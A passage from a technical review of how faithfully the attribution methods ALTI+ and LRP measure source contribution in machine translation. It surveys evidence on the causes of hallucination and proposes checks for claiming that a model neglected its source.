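### How faithful are ALTI+ and LRP?

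An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it matches what people expect. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Voita and colleagues chose LRP's positive-only rule by looking at heatmaps, which mainly tests plausibility. The main quantitative test of ALTI+'s cross-attention shares compared them with human word alignments. Ferrando and colleagues themselves say that an explanation can match human alignments without being faithful, and the reverse.

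Later work has sometimes overstated this evidence. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* states that ALTI+ "faithfully reflects model behavior" and cites Ferrando and colleagues. Neither the alignment test nor the experiment with the added unknown-word token in their paper checks whether a source share of 0.3 means less dependence on the source than 0.6.

The evidence is better for ALTI, the encoder-only method on which ALTI+ builds. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) tested it on text classifiers by erasing words. The comprehensiveness test removes the words a method ranks as most important and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and measures how well they preserve the prediction. If removing a review's top-ranked words lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.3,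 that suggests the method found words that mattered. ALTI did best on four datasets for all three models tested (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). It outperformed a version of integrated gradients, a common attribution method, by an average of 58% on comprehensiveness and 38% on sufficiency. But a classifier has no target prefix, so these tests can't validate the division between source and prefix.

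The evidence on LRP depends on the rules and the model. The comparison of newer rules with leave-one-out didn't include the rules that Voita and colleagues used for translation.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah et al., 2026) tests attribution methods by extracting attribution maps from a trained translation model and inserting them into the attention of a smaller student model. If a map captures how the larger model connects source and target words, it should help the student. Maps from attention weights, Value Zeroing and one gradient-based method improved BLEU the most across three language pairs. Five other gradient-based methods gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

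This result seems to favour attention, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. The student received maps computed from the complete target sentence, including words it had not yet generated, so a map could help by revealing something about the answer. The maps that helped most were also the ones that another Transformer could reproduce most accurately, so maps may score well because they resemble ordinary attention. The eight methods compared in the study's abstract do not include ALTI+ or LRP.

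A more direct test would check whether predictions with low source contribution change less when the source changes. A first step that needs little compute would be to correlate source contribution with contrastive log-probability, which compares predictions with and without the source.

### The case for contribution scores

A defender of these methods could argue that a detector doesn't need to be perfectly faithful. ALTI+ ranks fully detached German-English hallucinations almost perfectly without using an outside model. Not needing one is especially valuable for languages that models such as LaBSE handle badly.

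On some datasets, contributions also detect hallucinations better than attention weights do. On HalOmi, ALTI+ clearly outperformed the attention-based detector, which was close to chance. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by computing the same features with LRP and with attention weights, and their classifier did much better with LRP.

A high AUC for detecting hallucinations shows that source contribution scores are useful. It also makes it more likely that they reflect something real about how the model processes the source, since random numbers could not detect hallucinations. But detection results alone can't show whether the model neglected the source, the target prefix outweighed it, or the output was a stock phrase that needed little source information.

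### Different causes can produce the same score

Researchers have proposed at least four causes of hallucination: exposure bias, memorised training examples, noisy training pairs and scarce data. Part of the evidence for exposure bias is that minimum risk training made hallucinations rarer in one experiment and raised source contribution in another. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt ran the best experiments on memorisation and noise, changing the training data and examining the resulting models (*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, 2021).

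To measure memorisation, they trained ten German-English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each training pair $i$, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\text{average score with } i-\text{average score without } i$$

The score measures overlap with the reference translation. If a sentence scores 0.9 when it was in the training data and 0.3 when it wasn't, its memorisation value is 0.6. Highly memorised examples included odd text such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble."

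They then added one of 30 common words to the start of the source sentence. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of these words, compared with 1 of 100 random training sentences. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorisation by counting only exact matches with the entire reference.

Attention was also more concentrated for the memorised sentences, and the last source token received 35% of it, compared with 25% for random sentences. Many of the memorised sentences never produced a hallucination, so an unusual attention pattern may indicate memorised text whether or not the translation has failed.

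To test the effect of noisy data, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to the training set, about 12% of the total. They trained each model with a different pattern of noise and checked its translations of the same 21 source sentences.

| Wrong pairs added | German-English translations of 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 hallucinations |
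| Different sources, 21 repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
| The 21 test sources repeated, different targets | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
| The 21 test sources repeated, each with the same wrong target | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

These results are strong causal evidence that noisy pairs can produce hallucinations, and that the pattern of noise affects their type. The exact numbers are less reliable, since there were only 21 test sentences. From English to German, the noise settings in the three middle rows produced 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations. Ordinary evaluation would have missed the damage, because German-English BLEU on the normal test set stayed between 33.3 and 34.0, compared with 33.7 without noise.

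The last row shows why a detached output doesn't imply that the model neglected the source. To produce the matching wrong sentence for each of the 21 sources, the model had to tell the sources apart, so its outputs depended on the source even though a human would call them detached. Raunak and colleagues didn't measure source contribution, so it is unknown whether ALTI+ or LRP would show high source contribution for these outputs.

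*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* found signs of noisy data in much larger systems. Some toxic hallucinations exactly matched translations in the web text used to build the training data. SMaLL100 also copied toxic hallucinations from the larger model that had trained it, even though its source contributions were generally higher. Detached hallucinations were harder than repetitions to correct by switching to another M2M model, a difference the researchers attribute to the models' shared training data.

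Each proposed cause could plausibly lower source contribution, so identifying the cause requires other tests.

| Proposed cause | How it could lower source contribution | A test of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | An early mistake pulls later words towards the prefix | Correct the first wrong words and let the model continue |
| Memorised example | The source triggers a fixed piece of text | Retrain without the example |
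| Noisy training pairs | The model learns stock outputs for unrelated sources | Search the training data for the output, then remove the bad pairs and retrain |
| Scarce data | The model extracts little useful information from the source | Retrain with more parallel text |

The causes can also occur together. A model trained on little data may memorise more of it, and a stock phrase learned from noisy data may become the early mistake that exposure bias makes worse.

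### Did the multilingual study measure reliance on the source?

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports that detached hallucinations made up a larger proportion of all hallucinations in low-resource languages. It infers from the type of hallucination that models rely less on the source when translating to or from these languages.

The inference is partly circular, because the study identified detached hallucinations by their low ALTI+ scores. The proportion also gives no information about the large majority of translations, which aren't hallucinations.

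The study's appendix reports ALTI+ scores for all translations in each direction. The M2M models had lower source contributions for low-resource languages and for translation out of English. This result therefore doesn't depend on the type of hallucination. The study didn't test whether changing the source had less effect in those languages, or whether the lower contributions caused the hallucinations. Grammar and sentence length may also explain some of the difference between directions.

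The same study shows that higher source contribution doesn't guarantee a better translation. From English to German, SMaLL100 scored 81.1 on the quality metric COMET-22 despite its higher source contributions, while the largest M2M model scored 86.3. Across low-resource directions, hallucination rates fell as translation quality rose, but the correlation was much stronger for the M2M models (between −0.80 and −0.85) than for SMaLL100 (−0.39).

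### Checking a suspected case of source neglect

The following checks go from a low score to a defensible statement about the model. The first four don't require any retraining.

1. **Compare the score with matched controls.** Use good translations from the same model and direction, with similar lengths. If the suspicious output is a stock sentence, also score it with a source that it translates correctly.

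2. **Check whether the translation is detached.** Ask a bilingual reader if possible. Otherwise, use a semantic similarity score such as LaBSE, or BLASER-QE for languages that LaBSE covers poorly.

3. **Swap the source.** Keep the translation fixed and use forced decoding to compare its probability under its own source and under several unrelated sources of similar length. Deleting the source is simpler, but an empty source is itself unusual input. Suppose that the average log-probability per token is −0.60 with the right source and −0.65 with unrelated ones. If good translations fall from −0.60 to −4.60, the source made very little difference to the suspicious one. Look at the first few tokens separately, since later ones may be easy to predict from the prefix.

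4. **Use a second attribution method.** Compute both ALTI+ and LRP, and compare each score with controls from the same method. Agreement makes an artefact of one method less likely. It can't rule out a source that counted against the output, because both methods discard opposing evidence. The swap can reveal this, since the translation would then be more probable with an unrelated source than with its own.

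5. **Intervene before claiming a cause.** For example, strengthen cross-attention slightly and translate again. Compare the result with new translations made by another random change, such as dropout, because simply trying again corrects many hallucinations.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran a useful version of the swap, although they tested a trained hallucination detector instead of a translation model. The detector's AUC was 0.970 with the correct sources, 0.54 with swapped sources and 0.51 with missing sources. In both of the latter cases, it flagged every sentence. It had therefore learned to compare the translation with the source. But a version that saw only the English translation still reached 0.850, because the artificial errors left clues in the text. A similar text-only baseline would measure how much of ALTI+'s success comes from recognisable stock sentences.

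The results of the checks determine how strong a statement can be:

| Result | Wording that it permits |
|---|---|
| The score is low compared with matched controls | "ALTI+ attributes an unusually small share of this translation to the source." |
| A reader also finds the translation detached | "This is a detached translation with low source contribution." |
| Swapping the source also has much less effect than in the controls | "The model made little use of the source for this translation." |
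| Strengthening the source also corrects the error more often than random changes do | "Weak use of the source contributed to this error." |

If the score is low but swapping the source greatly lowers the translation's probability, the model did not ignore the source. It may have learned to connect that source with the wrong text, as in Raunak and colleagues' experiment with repeated wrong pairs, and the training data would be the next place to look.
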